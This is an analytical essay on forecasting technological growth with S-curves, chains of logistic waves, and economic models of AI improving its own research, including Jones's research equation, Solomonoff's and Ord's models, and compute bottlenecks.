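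Money is the easiest input to check. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* reports that the IEA's 2025 outlook put that year's investment at $580 billion for data centres and $540 billion for oil. If data centre investment doubled every year, it would reach $4.6 trillion in 2028, about 4% of current world economic output, and $18.6 trillion in 2030, about 16%. Growth that fast would almost certainly have to end before 2030. At 20% a year, investment would take more than 11 years to reach $4.6 trillion, so when it reaches a limit depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

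The same outlook expects data centres' electricity consumption to double by 2030. This is a projection of their use, not of the most they could obtain. They account for less than 10% of the expected growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, so in principle they could get more by outbidding other users. That would be harder in the United States, where the IEA expects data centres to account for more than half of demand growth over the next decade.

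The IEA's record is mixed evidence for how far to trust this projection. A study of its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but its projections for solar were much too low. Data centres are part of energy demand, but like solar, they are a small, fast-growing category.

Even a firm limit on electricity would not set an equally firm limit on computing. Suppose data centres' electricity use doubles in six years while chips perform 40% more computation per unit of electricity each year. Total computation then grows 15-fold. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed for a given result every year, the data centres can produce nearly a thousand times as many results at the end as at the start. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much faster output can grow than an input.

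Capability can keep rising after an input stops growing, since research on a constant budget can bring steady gains. It could also stall while computing power is still growing, for example if developers ran out of useful training data.

A projection of inputs gives a date after which the current growth rate becomes doubtful, but it doesn't give the ceiling, L. To estimate L, a forecaster would also have to know how capability depends on computing power at scales nobody has yet tried.

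## Sums and products of S-curves

Many ceilings apply to only one technology, while a forecaster's chart tracks the best technology at each point, or all of them together. Jets, for example, raised the airspeed record far above the limit for propeller planes. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on computing in genetics, explains decades of roughly exponential growth in computing as many S-curves on top of one another, each from a different innovation. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) holds that S-curves describe single components or product generations, while the record for a whole field grows exponentially. It cites Rebecca Henderson's 1995 study of optical lithography, a method of printing circuits with light, in which an apparent levelling off did not last.

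Each S-curve in such a chain is a wave. A chain of waves looks exponential only under certain conditions, which depend on whether the waves add or multiply.

### Adding waves

Adding suits a quantity like electricity supply, where a new kind of power plant adds its output to that of the old kinds. Suppose every wave is a logistic with the same time scale, w, which is the time a wave takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) while it is far below its ceiling. Its early growth rate is then 1/w. Suppose also that a new wave reaches its midpoint every τ years, and that its ceiling is c times the one before. If wave 0 has a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint in year 0, wave i has a ceiling of c^i and its midpoint in year iτ. The total is

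A(t) = Σ c^i / (1 + e^(−(t − iτ)/w))

After τ years, each wave has reached the stage that its predecessor was at, but it is c times as large. In a long series, the total therefore multiplies by c every τ years, and its average growth rate is

ln(c)/τ

If all the ceilings are equal, c is 1 and this rate is zero. The total still rises, but only in a straight line. For example, if each new kind of power plant eventually supplies 100 gigawatts and one arrives every ten years, capacity grows by an average of 10 gigawatts a year, so the second wave doubles the total but the eleventh adds only 10%.

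The growth rate of a sum is a weighted average of the growth rates of its parts. No wave with time scale w grows faster than 1/w, so the total can't either. If each wave is c times larger than the last and arrives τ years later, the total grows at an average rate of ln(c)/τ, which must therefore be less than 1/w. Tenfold larger waves every two years, each with a time scale of one year, would break this limit, because ln(10)/2 is 1.15 and 1/w is 1. In that model, the early use of waves centuries away would already exceed everything in use today, and the sum would be infinite.

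With c = 10, τ = 5 years and w = 1 year, the average growth rate is 46% a year, which is a doubling time of 18 months. When wave 0 is at its midpoint, it contributes 0.50, the earlier waves 0.11 and the later ones 0.07, for a total of 0.68. The total is 1.85 two and a half years later and 6.82 after another two and a half. It grows by a factor of about 2.7 in the first half-cycle and 3.7 in the second, while a steady exponential would grow by 3.2 in each. The growth rate varies between 36% and 56% a year, but the total stays within about 8% of the exponential, a gap small enough that ordinary noise would hide it.

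Sharper waves make the total rise in steps. If w is half a year, the total grows by a factor of 1.9 in one half of each cycle and 5.2 in the other, though the average rate is the same.

The table compares an endless series that begins with wave 0 with one that stops after four waves.

| Year | Endless series | Four waves | Growth of the four-wave total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | ×11.7 |
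| 10 | 68 | 68 | ×10.1 |
| 15 | 682 | 610 | ×9.0 |
| 20 | 6,822 | 1,104 | ×1.8 |
| 25 | 68,224 | 1,111 | ×1.01 |

In year 15 the last wave is at its midpoint, and the total is still growing at 41% a year, well within the normal range. The rate falls below that range about three months later. Even perfect measurements of the growth rate in year 15 would not show that no fifth wave is coming, although the total is within one doubling of its final ceiling.

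A record, such as the airspeed record, follows the best technology rather than the sum of all of them. The best and the sum are close when each ceiling is ten times the last, because all the finished waves add up to only 11% of the current wave's ceiling.

### Multiplying waves

The gains from improvements to the same machine often multiply. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives the example of a better type of circuit, more efficient wiring, and pipelining, which lets a processor start one instruction before it has finished the last. If each doubles a computer's speed, all three together make it eight times as fast.

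Suppose each wave eventually multiplies capability by M. Before the wave begins it multiplies capability by 1, which means it has no effect. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so if each wave's effect on the logarithm follows a logistic,

ln A(t) = ln(M) × Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − iτ)/w))

This is the sum of waves with equal ceilings again, but now the straight line is in the logarithm of A, which makes A itself exponential. Its average growth rate is

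ln(M)/τ

With M = 10 and τ = 5 years the rate is 46% a year, as before. Each wave now multiplies the level by the same factor, but the absolute gains still have to grow. The first tenfold improvement takes the level from 1 to 10, and the fourth takes it from 1,000 to 10,000, a gain a thousand times as large. A forecaster who multiplies waves has to explain why a tenfold improvement is still possible after three others, which is the same problem as explaining why each added wave is larger than the last.

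### A product whose growth slows down

A theorem by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, seems to contradict this result. They also multiply evenly spaced waves together, but the growth rate of their product keeps falling. Their model is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), x is time in units of w, k is the number of components, and α ≥ 2 is the spacing of their midpoints.

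Long before its midpoint, each component is tiny and grows exponentially at a rate of 1. Long after, it is nearly constant. Before the first midpoint all k components are growing, so their product grows at a rate of k. One component stops growing around each midpoint, and the rate falls to k − 1, then k − 2, and eventually to zero. Between the first midpoint and the last, the product is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

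On a logarithmic chart this is a parabola that bends downward. The growth rate falls, so strictly speaking the exponential phase ends around the first midpoint. Ge and colleagues describe progress as continuing exponentially until the final inflection point, but with a shrinking base, which means a falling growth rate.

The table shows average annual growth rates for four components with midpoints in years 5, 10, 15 and 20 and a time scale of one year. The last column uses waves that each multiply capability by ten.

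| Years | Ge and colleagues' product | Waves that start from no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.9 | 0.23 |
| 5–10 | 3.0 | 0.46 |
| 10–15 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| 15–20 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 20–25 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The results differ because the two models assume different starting times for growth. In the theorem, every component grows from the start, even the one whose midpoint is 20 years away. No new component joins later, so the number that are growing can only fall. In the other model, a wave has no effect until it begins, and new waves start to grow as old ones finish. A factor that grows from 1 to M at a rate of at most 1/w needs roughly w × ln(M) years. If one starts every τ years, an average of w × ln(M)/τ of them are growing at any time, which gives a steady total growth rate of ln(M)/τ.

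Which version is more realistic depends on the technology. In the theorem, a component near zero makes the whole product near zero. That suits parts that are useless without each other, such as an engine and its fuel supply, but not reasoning in language models, which is Ge and colleagues' example. They argue for multiplying because reasoning can't exist without a strong base model, while a strong base model is useful by itself and reasoning makes it much more useful. A factor that starts at 1 describes this better. The version they fit to METR's time horizons has such a factor, since it multiplies base capability by 1 plus a term that is zero for models without reasoning. They dropped the 1, along with many of the parameters, to simplify the proof.

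The theorem is therefore weak evidence that growth slows while new waves are still arriving. In both versions, though, growth ends when the waves run out. Ge and colleagues note that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but that more are not guaranteed. They present their model as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, not a refutation of it, and say that the multiplicative assumption needs much more testing.

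### Finding the waves in a record

Loglet analysis splits a historical record into logistic waves. Perrin Meyer and Jesse Ausubel developed it at Rockefeller University, and the name combines "logistic" and "wavelet". *Bi-logistic growth* (Meyer, 1994) describes the case of two waves, which can overlap or follow one another.

1. Look for periods of fast growth followed by a flattening, and guess each wave's size, date and speed.
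2. Have a computer adjust all the parameters together until the combined curve fits the data as closely as possible.
3. To check one wave, subtract the others and divide what remains by that wave's ceiling. If the result is F, a plot of ln(F/(1 − F)) against time should be a straight line.
4. Resample the data and repeat the fit to see how much the parameters vary.

Fitting the raw data assumes that the waves add, and fitting the logarithms assumes that they multiply.

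In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) applied the method to the logarithm of the number of transistors per square millimetre. They used density because chips have also grown larger, which raises the number of transistors per chip even if the transistors don't shrink. They took the densest chip from Fairchild or, later, Intel for each year from 1959 to 2013, and found six waves.

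| Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% of the wave | Density multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | – |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 19 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 22 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | about 15 |

The factors follow from the ceilings that Burg and Ausubel report. The last factor uses a final ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, the top of their confidence interval, because the value printed in the paper is nearly a thousand times higher and must be a misprint.

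These waves are close to the equal multiplicative waves of the simple model. Their midpoints are 8.4 years apart on average, and the growth rate ln(M)/τ gives a doubling time of about 26 months. For comparison, Burg and Ausubel fitted an exponential whose rate changes once. It doubles every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that.

They also found that each wave ended in at least three years of negligible growth, so density rose quickly during only about two-thirds of the period. This finding is less certain. The algorithm that supplied their initial guesses searched for rises followed by flat stretches of at least four years and was biased towards steady states, so it was likely to find plateaus. The record also covers one company at a time. If Intel sold the same design for years while a competitor moved ahead, the industry's record would be smoother than Intel's.

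Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, offer another way to describe repeated growth. They use a single logistic process whose ceiling itself rises along an S-curve as people invent and adopt technologies that lift the limit:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L(t))

Here L(t) is the moving ceiling. They applied the model to the populations of England and Japan, both of which grew in two pulses. The model suits cases where the thing that grows stays the same and only its limit changes. A forecaster still has to predict when the limit will rise.

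### How many waves to use

Each wave adds three parameters: a size, a date and a speed. With enough waves, a forecaster can fit almost any rising record, including its noise. Burg and Ausubel choose among models with the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which works like Epoch's BIC but has a different penalty for extra parameters:

2p + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

for p parameters and n data points. With 50 points, two waves (six parameters) incur a penalty of 14, and six waves (18 parameters) incur a penalty of 58. The second term makes the penalty rise steeply as the parameters start to use up the data.

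The exponential with one change of rate scored −26, two waves scored −40 and six waves scored −46. The first improvement looks decisive and the second modest. However, such scores, like a regression's standard errors, are usually calculated as if the errors in different years were independent. In chip records they aren't, so a curve with more waves can score better by following runs of good or bad years. The scores therefore probably overstate the case for six waves.

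A forecaster can also check whether each wave corresponds to a known change in technology. Burg and Ausubel link their waves to advances such as the planar transistor of 1959, Intel's silicon-gate process of 1971 and, in the 1990s, lithography with deep-ultraviolet lasers. Some of these links are plausible, but Burg and Ausubel made them after fitting the curve, and there have been so many advances in chips that almost any date would be close to one. Listing the major advances first and then checking whether the waves started at those dates would provide better evidence.

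As with simpler curves, a stricter test is to hold back the latest data and try to forecast them.

Even a good decomposition is most informative about finished waves. The current wave's ceiling is as hard to estimate as that of any unfinished S-curve, and the next wave may not appear in the data.

The number of waves also affects the forecast directly. A sum of finitely many logistics has to level off at the sum of their ceilings, and a product has to level off at the product of their ceilings. Someone who fits three waves has therefore assumed a plateau before looking at the data, which can influence only when the plateau comes and how high it is.

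A longer chain of waves can level off too. *Fractal aspects of natural growth* (Modis, 1994) analyses one large logistic as a series of smaller ones. For example, six waves of sizes 10, 90, 400, 400, 90 and 10 bring the total to 10, 100, 500, 900, 990 and 1,000. These totals almost exactly follow a logistic with a ceiling of 1,000. After two waves, the total seems to be growing tenfold per wave. All six waves arrive on time, but the total stops growing because the later ones are smaller.

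Burg and Ausubel fit a large logistic of this kind through the midpoints of their six waves and project that transistor density will level off after one or possibly two more waves. They rightly call this a speculative leap, since fitting three parameters to six points leaves the ceiling very uncertain.

### Three waves of AI systems

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fit a sum of waves to the history of AI. Their main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems, with 60 yearly values between 1950 and 2023. They chose three waves to match the usual history of the field, in which two periods of enthusiasm ended in disappointment and deep learning began a third.

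The fitted waves have ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The table compares this fit with those of other models. AIC is a simpler version of AICc, and lower values are again better.

| Model | AIC | Average percentage error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three waves | 168.6 | 3% | 0.9996 |
| Log-periodic power law | 168.9 | 15% | 0.9995 |
| One logistic | 371.1 | 50% | 0.985 |
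| Exponential | 443.7 | 35% | 0.945 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the current wave, the third, is growing fastest around 2024 and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. Their fitted curve for this wave reaches 92% of its ceiling in 2035 and 97% in 2040. They argue that the exponential's poor fit strongly refutes the view that AI will keep growing exponentially.

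The fit doesn't support that conclusion. By AIC, the three waves are practically tied with the log-periodic power law, a formula best known from research on financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. The two models fit the past about equally well but imply opposite futures. The exponential's poor fit reflects only the slow decades between past waves, which it can't follow.

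The third wave's ceiling is also an extrapolation. The data end before the wave's midpoint, at about 42% of its estimated ceiling, which is slightly less than the half that Debecker and Modis's rule calls for.

Jin and colleagues check their result by fitting a single logistic to the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023 (16 points). The fitted midpoint is in late 2024, close to the first result. This agreement provides limited support because both series measure the output of the same research community and both end while still rising steeply. The midpoints for individual fields range from 2018 for data structures and algorithms to 2026 for human–computer interaction. Jin and colleagues also fit logistics to the number of internet users and the number of transistors in new graphics chips, and expect both to near saturation after 2035, which would limit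 data and computing power.

A more basic problem is that a count of systems or papers doesn't measure capability. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each add one to the count, though METR puts their time horizons at about 4 minutes and 12 hours. The third wave's curve implies about 96 new notable systems in 2024 and about 10 in 2040. The count could fall that far either because progress had stopped or because a few companies were building ever more capable systems at such expense that no one else could compete.

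The plateau will also hold only if there is no fourth wave. Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out, as happened with the first two. The size of a fourth wave is hard to predict from their fit, since the second ceiling was 4 times the first and the third was 26 times the second. Multiplying the third ceiling by those ratios gives a fourth ceiling of about 7,000 to 44,000 systems.

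### Whether the next wave arrives in time

An exponential built from waves continues only if each successor is ready when the current technology slows down. Modis's rule for a smooth succession is that the new wave should have completed 3% of its growth when the old one has completed about 90%. The rule specifies when a successor should arrive, but it gives no reason to expect that one will arrive then. For two logistics with the same time scale, the rule puts the midpoints about 5.7w apart, close to the 5w in the example above.

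Kurzweil argues that successor technologies do arrive. He plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines and computers, and finds five technologies in succession: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each follows an S-curve, and pressure to replace it grows as it nears its limit, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially or faster. By his estimate, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

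One reason to expect this pattern is that many groups pursue different approaches at once, and only one has to succeed. If 20 independent lines of research each have a 5% chance per year of producing a successor, the chance of at least one success is 64% in any year and 95% over three years. Funding also shifts toward alternatives when a method stalls. While the method is improving quickly, a rival has to surpass performance that keeps rising, but after it stalls, any rival that keeps improving will eventually overtake it, so the reward for finding one goes up. Forecasters also tend to overlook successors, since the obstacles facing a current technology are easy to list and the technology that will get around them may not have a name yet.

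These arguments are weaker if the lines of research share an obstacle. Twenty approaches to faster chips that all need cheaper electricity may fail together. The number of lines can also shrink. If it drops from 20 to five, the chance of a successor in a given year falls from 64% to 23%.

The historical record is weaker evidence for continued growth than it appears. Kurzweil's computing series contains four successful transitions between technologies and no failures, so Laplace's rule would give the next transition a 5/6 chance of success. That estimate is probably too high, because people study the history of computing precisely because it went so well. The airspeed record also kept rising through several changes of engine type, but then stood for fifty years.

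Kurzweil's forecast of the following transition was partly right. He expected the shrinking of transistors to reach its limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, with carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing among the candidates. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but the main processors are still silicon, and none of these candidates has replaced them. He also expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 in late 2022, performs roughly 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second, about 1/400 of what he forecast per dollar. The low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

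The mathematics does not determine how long a flat period lasts. The midpoints of Burg and Ausubel's chip waves are 6 to 11 years apart, and those of Jin and colleagues' AI waves are 36 and 31 years apart. In the example with tenfold waves every five years, a wave that is two years late leaves the total a factor of 2.5 below its old trend, and one that is five years late leaves it a factor of ten below. The shortfall is permanent unless a later wave comes early or is unusually large.

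Over long periods, irregular waves therefore behave much like the random walk with drift, in which shocks to the level persist. If the gaps between waves average five years with a standard deviation of two, the number of waves in 20 years is about four, give or take 0.8. If each wave is a tenfold gain, this variation produces an error of about a factor of six either way, even for a forecaster who knows the average size and spacing exactly.

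Good ideas may also get scarcer or more expensive. Burg and Ausubel write that each new pulse of chip improvement has required exponentially growing investment in research and development. Nagy and colleagues say the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, while *The real cost of sequencing* says every four. Even at the slower rate, the cost rises more than fourfold between one chip wave and the next. The market has to grow enough to pay for this, and Burg and Ausubel suggest that demand from AI could pay for the next wave. If the market doesn't grow enough, the gaps between waves will get longer, and if the gaps double while the waves stay the same size, the growth rate halves.

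A forecaster can look for the successor directly. In the tenfold example, when the current wave is at its midpoint, the next one has reached less than 1% of its own ceiling but already makes up 10% of the total. Two and a half years later it makes up 41%. If a technology is past its midpoint and nothing else contributes more than a trace, the next wave is probably late. This check works less well for a record, because a record includes only the leading technology. A record of disk capacity, for example, would have left out the small drives that Christensen studied.

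## Growth when a technology improves its own research

The growth models so far assume that a technology doesn't affect the research that improves it. This is roughly true of aircraft, since faster aircraft do little to speed up the work of aeronautical engineers. But each generation of computers helps to design the next, and a good enough AI system could do AI research itself. When a technology contributes to its own research in this way, a constant growth rate may be the wrong default.

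The argument that growth will accelerate has four premises:

1. Progress in the technology depends on the research ability that goes into it.
2. The technology raises that ability.
3. The gain in ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. No other input, such as computing power or data, holds the research back.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that even with research fully automated, progress can still fizzle out if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short. They look for the conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if human labour, computing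 power and other outside inputs stop growing.

### How much AI research depends on research ability

Part of the progress in AI comes from buying more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year computing per dollar rises 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together these raise effective compute, the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms, about 11-fold a year. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, algorithms would improve 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold. The exponential growth rate of effective compute would rise by only 45%, because hardware spending and computing per dollar would grow as before.

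Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further gains in A do nothing until T catches up. If A and T have always risen together, this formula fits the past exactly as well as C = A × T, in which better algorithms always help. The two formulas give opposite forecasts for a world in which the supply of chips stops growing and AI takes over the research.

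The evidence that AI raises research ability is better, though much of it is self-reported. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4-fold with Claude Mythos Preview. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. When Anthropic compared AI systems' research decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

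AI may help with only some parts of the research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45%, and making it 100 times as efficient reduces it by 49.5%. However much that process improves, overall efficiency can't more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

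### Solving the feedback equation

The equation dA/dt = kA^r, already used for the hyperbola, summarizes the whole argument in the feedback exponent r. When A rises by 1%, the absolute gain per year rises by about r%. For any r except 1, the solution satisfies

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

where A₀ is the starting level. If r is below 1, A grows as a power of time, roughly as t^(1/(1−r)). With r = 0.8, for example, it eventually grows as t^5, which is fast, but its growth rate keeps falling. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the solution is

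A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(r−1))

and A becomes infinite at t*. That date is 1/((r − 1)g₀), where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year with r = 1.2 would reach infinity in ten years.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 this ratio is 0.87, so the second, third and fourth doublings take 0.87, 0.76 and 0.66 times as long as the first. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first.

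The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Ratio of successive doubling times | Years for ten doublings | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 | never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

Near the threshold, values of r that lead to opposite long-run behaviour are hard to tell apart. Ten doublings take 11.7 years with r = 0.95 and 8.6 years with r = 1.05. Noisy data could fit either curve, although growth keeps slowing on the first and the second reaches infinity after 29 years.

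### Jones's research equation

The feedback equation doesn't say where r comes from. Most economic models of AI research derive it from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the percentage growth rate produced by a team of fixed size halves when A quadruples.

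If L is constant, the feedback exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Steady exponential growth then requires more and more researchers.

AI can change this by supplying the researchers. Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and C the computing power available for research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

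dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C held constant, this is the feedback equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is superexponential if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, λ/β, are greater than 1.

The exponent r is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is, but the two generally differ in size. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and r is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2 but r is 1.05, so growth from the same initial rate takes twice as long to reach infinity. An estimate of λ/β alone can therefore show whether growth will accelerate in this model, but not how quickly.

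The ratio also gives the effect of a one-time boost. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive and then stops improving them. Progress speeds up at first, but it uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate drifts back to its old value. Lasting acceleration would require productivity to keep growing. The technology's level ends up 4^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been without the boost. If λ/β is 1 and efficiency normally triples every year, the boost eventually puts the technology about 15 months ahead of schedule.

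### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate λ/β from two growth rates. In Jones's equation, technology can grow at a constant rate only if research effort grows too, and then

λ/β = growth rate of the technology / growth rate of research effort

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues collected such data in 2020. Transistor density had risen by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it had risen more than 18-fold, or about 7% a year. The ratio of the first growth rate to the second is therefore about 5. For the whole American economy, their figures imply a ratio of only about 0.3.

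For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year and assume that research effort did too. They base the assumption about research effort on staff at leading AI companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and on the world's stock of AI chips, which grew 3.3-fold. These rates give a λ/β of 1, which is exactly at the threshold.

They list but don't use other estimates of algorithmic progress, which give very different answers. The table is based on their assumption that research effort triples every year.

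| Estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Initial training, central estimate | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages, a higher estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

Research effort is also hard to measure. Its growth rate should be an average of the growth of staff, computing power for experiments and AI labour, weighted by what companies spend on each, but companies don't publish those spending shares. If effort only doubled each year, every ratio in the table would be about 1.6 times as high. Effort may also be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

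These estimates are too uncertain to show whether λ/β is above or below 1. But they rule out treating a constant rate as the natural result of automated research, because a constant rate requires λ and β to be exactly equal.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI increases the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the added researchers may spend their time waiting for results.

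How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour increases 100-fold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 1 it rises 10-fold, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it doesn't quite double, however many researchers AI adds.

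Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated that labour could replace computing power fairly easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which allowed for experiments getting larger as the leading AI models did. Four companies over eleven years provide too little data to determine which estimate is right.

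The same disagreement can be expressed in terms of the feedback exponent r. If labour has a fixed share s of research spending and the elasticity is 1, adding AI researchers to a fixed supply of computing power gives r = 1 + sλ − β. If s is a third, λ/β has to exceed 3, rather than 1, for growth to accelerate. Every estimate in the table above would then rule out a software-driven acceleration.

But more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If doubling efficiency halves the computing power per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the exponent goes back to 1 + λ − β. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test each idea at the scale of the latest and largest model, the growing size of the experiments cancels the savings.

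Companies can also buy more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger model, where it can help sustain an acceleration or sustain one by itself. The loop is slower than improving software, because companies have to build factories and power plants. It also faces political resistance. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

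### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was one of the first to write this feedback as equations. He assumed that computing power per dollar was doubling every four years and that its growth rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so once AI systems did as much computer science as humans, the doubling time would fall to two years.

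In a simplified version that starts at that point, the next doubling takes two years and makes the AI researchers twice as fast. The doubling after that takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on. Computing power therefore becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years.

Solomonoff's own model is more gradual, because the AI systems have to be bought:

dc/dt = Rx

(1/x) dx/dt = ac

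Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both humans and machines, with the human part equal to 1. Computing power per dollar is x, also 1 at the start, and R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. The constant a is ln 2 / 4, which gives a four-year doubling time when c is 1. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the feedback exponent is 2. Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity after 4.6 years if the budget R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

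The model assumes that the same researchers always produce the same percentage improvement, so λ is 1 and β is zero. The 18-fold rise in chip research contradicts this assumption, but correcting it changes the result only modestly. If λ/β is 5 and λ is 1, then β is 0.2 and r is 1.8 instead of 2, so the infinite series of doublings takes 2.3 times as long as the first doubling instead of twice as long. Solomonoff doubted the singularity for another reason. Computing had kept improving only because radically new technologies arrived in time, and he admitted that relying on undiscovered ones was a matter of faith. He still thought the AI community could grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years.

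### A minimum length for each research cycle

A new chip takes time to manufacture and a new AI model takes time to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that this delay matters more to a singularity than the size of each improvement.

Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², a quantity that starts at 1 reaches infinity at time 1. If improvements instead arrive only at the end of a research cycle that takes one unit of time, and each cycle adds A², the quantity goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is far faster than exponential, but the quantity is only 2 at time 1, when the continuous version becomes infinite. Any finite period contains a finite number of cycles, each of which adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity.

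Shorter cycles can restore the singularity, but only if their lengths add up to a finite time. Lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum. In the second case, even enormous gains in each cycle would not make the technology's level infinite by any date. If the cycles shrink fast enough, a small constant gain in each one is enough. Ord therefore finds that a singularity requires both a finite total for the cycle lengths and an infinite total for the gains.

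If cycles have a minimum length, the first condition fails. Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one is 10% shorter. Without a minimum, infinitely many cycles fit into ten years. With a minimum of three months, the cycles stop shrinking after the first 14, which take a little under eight years and raise capability about 16,000-fold. Growth then becomes exponential again, with a doubling time of three months instead of a year. At the ten-year mark, capability is about 8 million times its starting level.

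Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some research loops, such as rewriting the instructions an AI agent runs on, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Training a better base model takes months, and replacing the machines that print circuits on chips takes decades.

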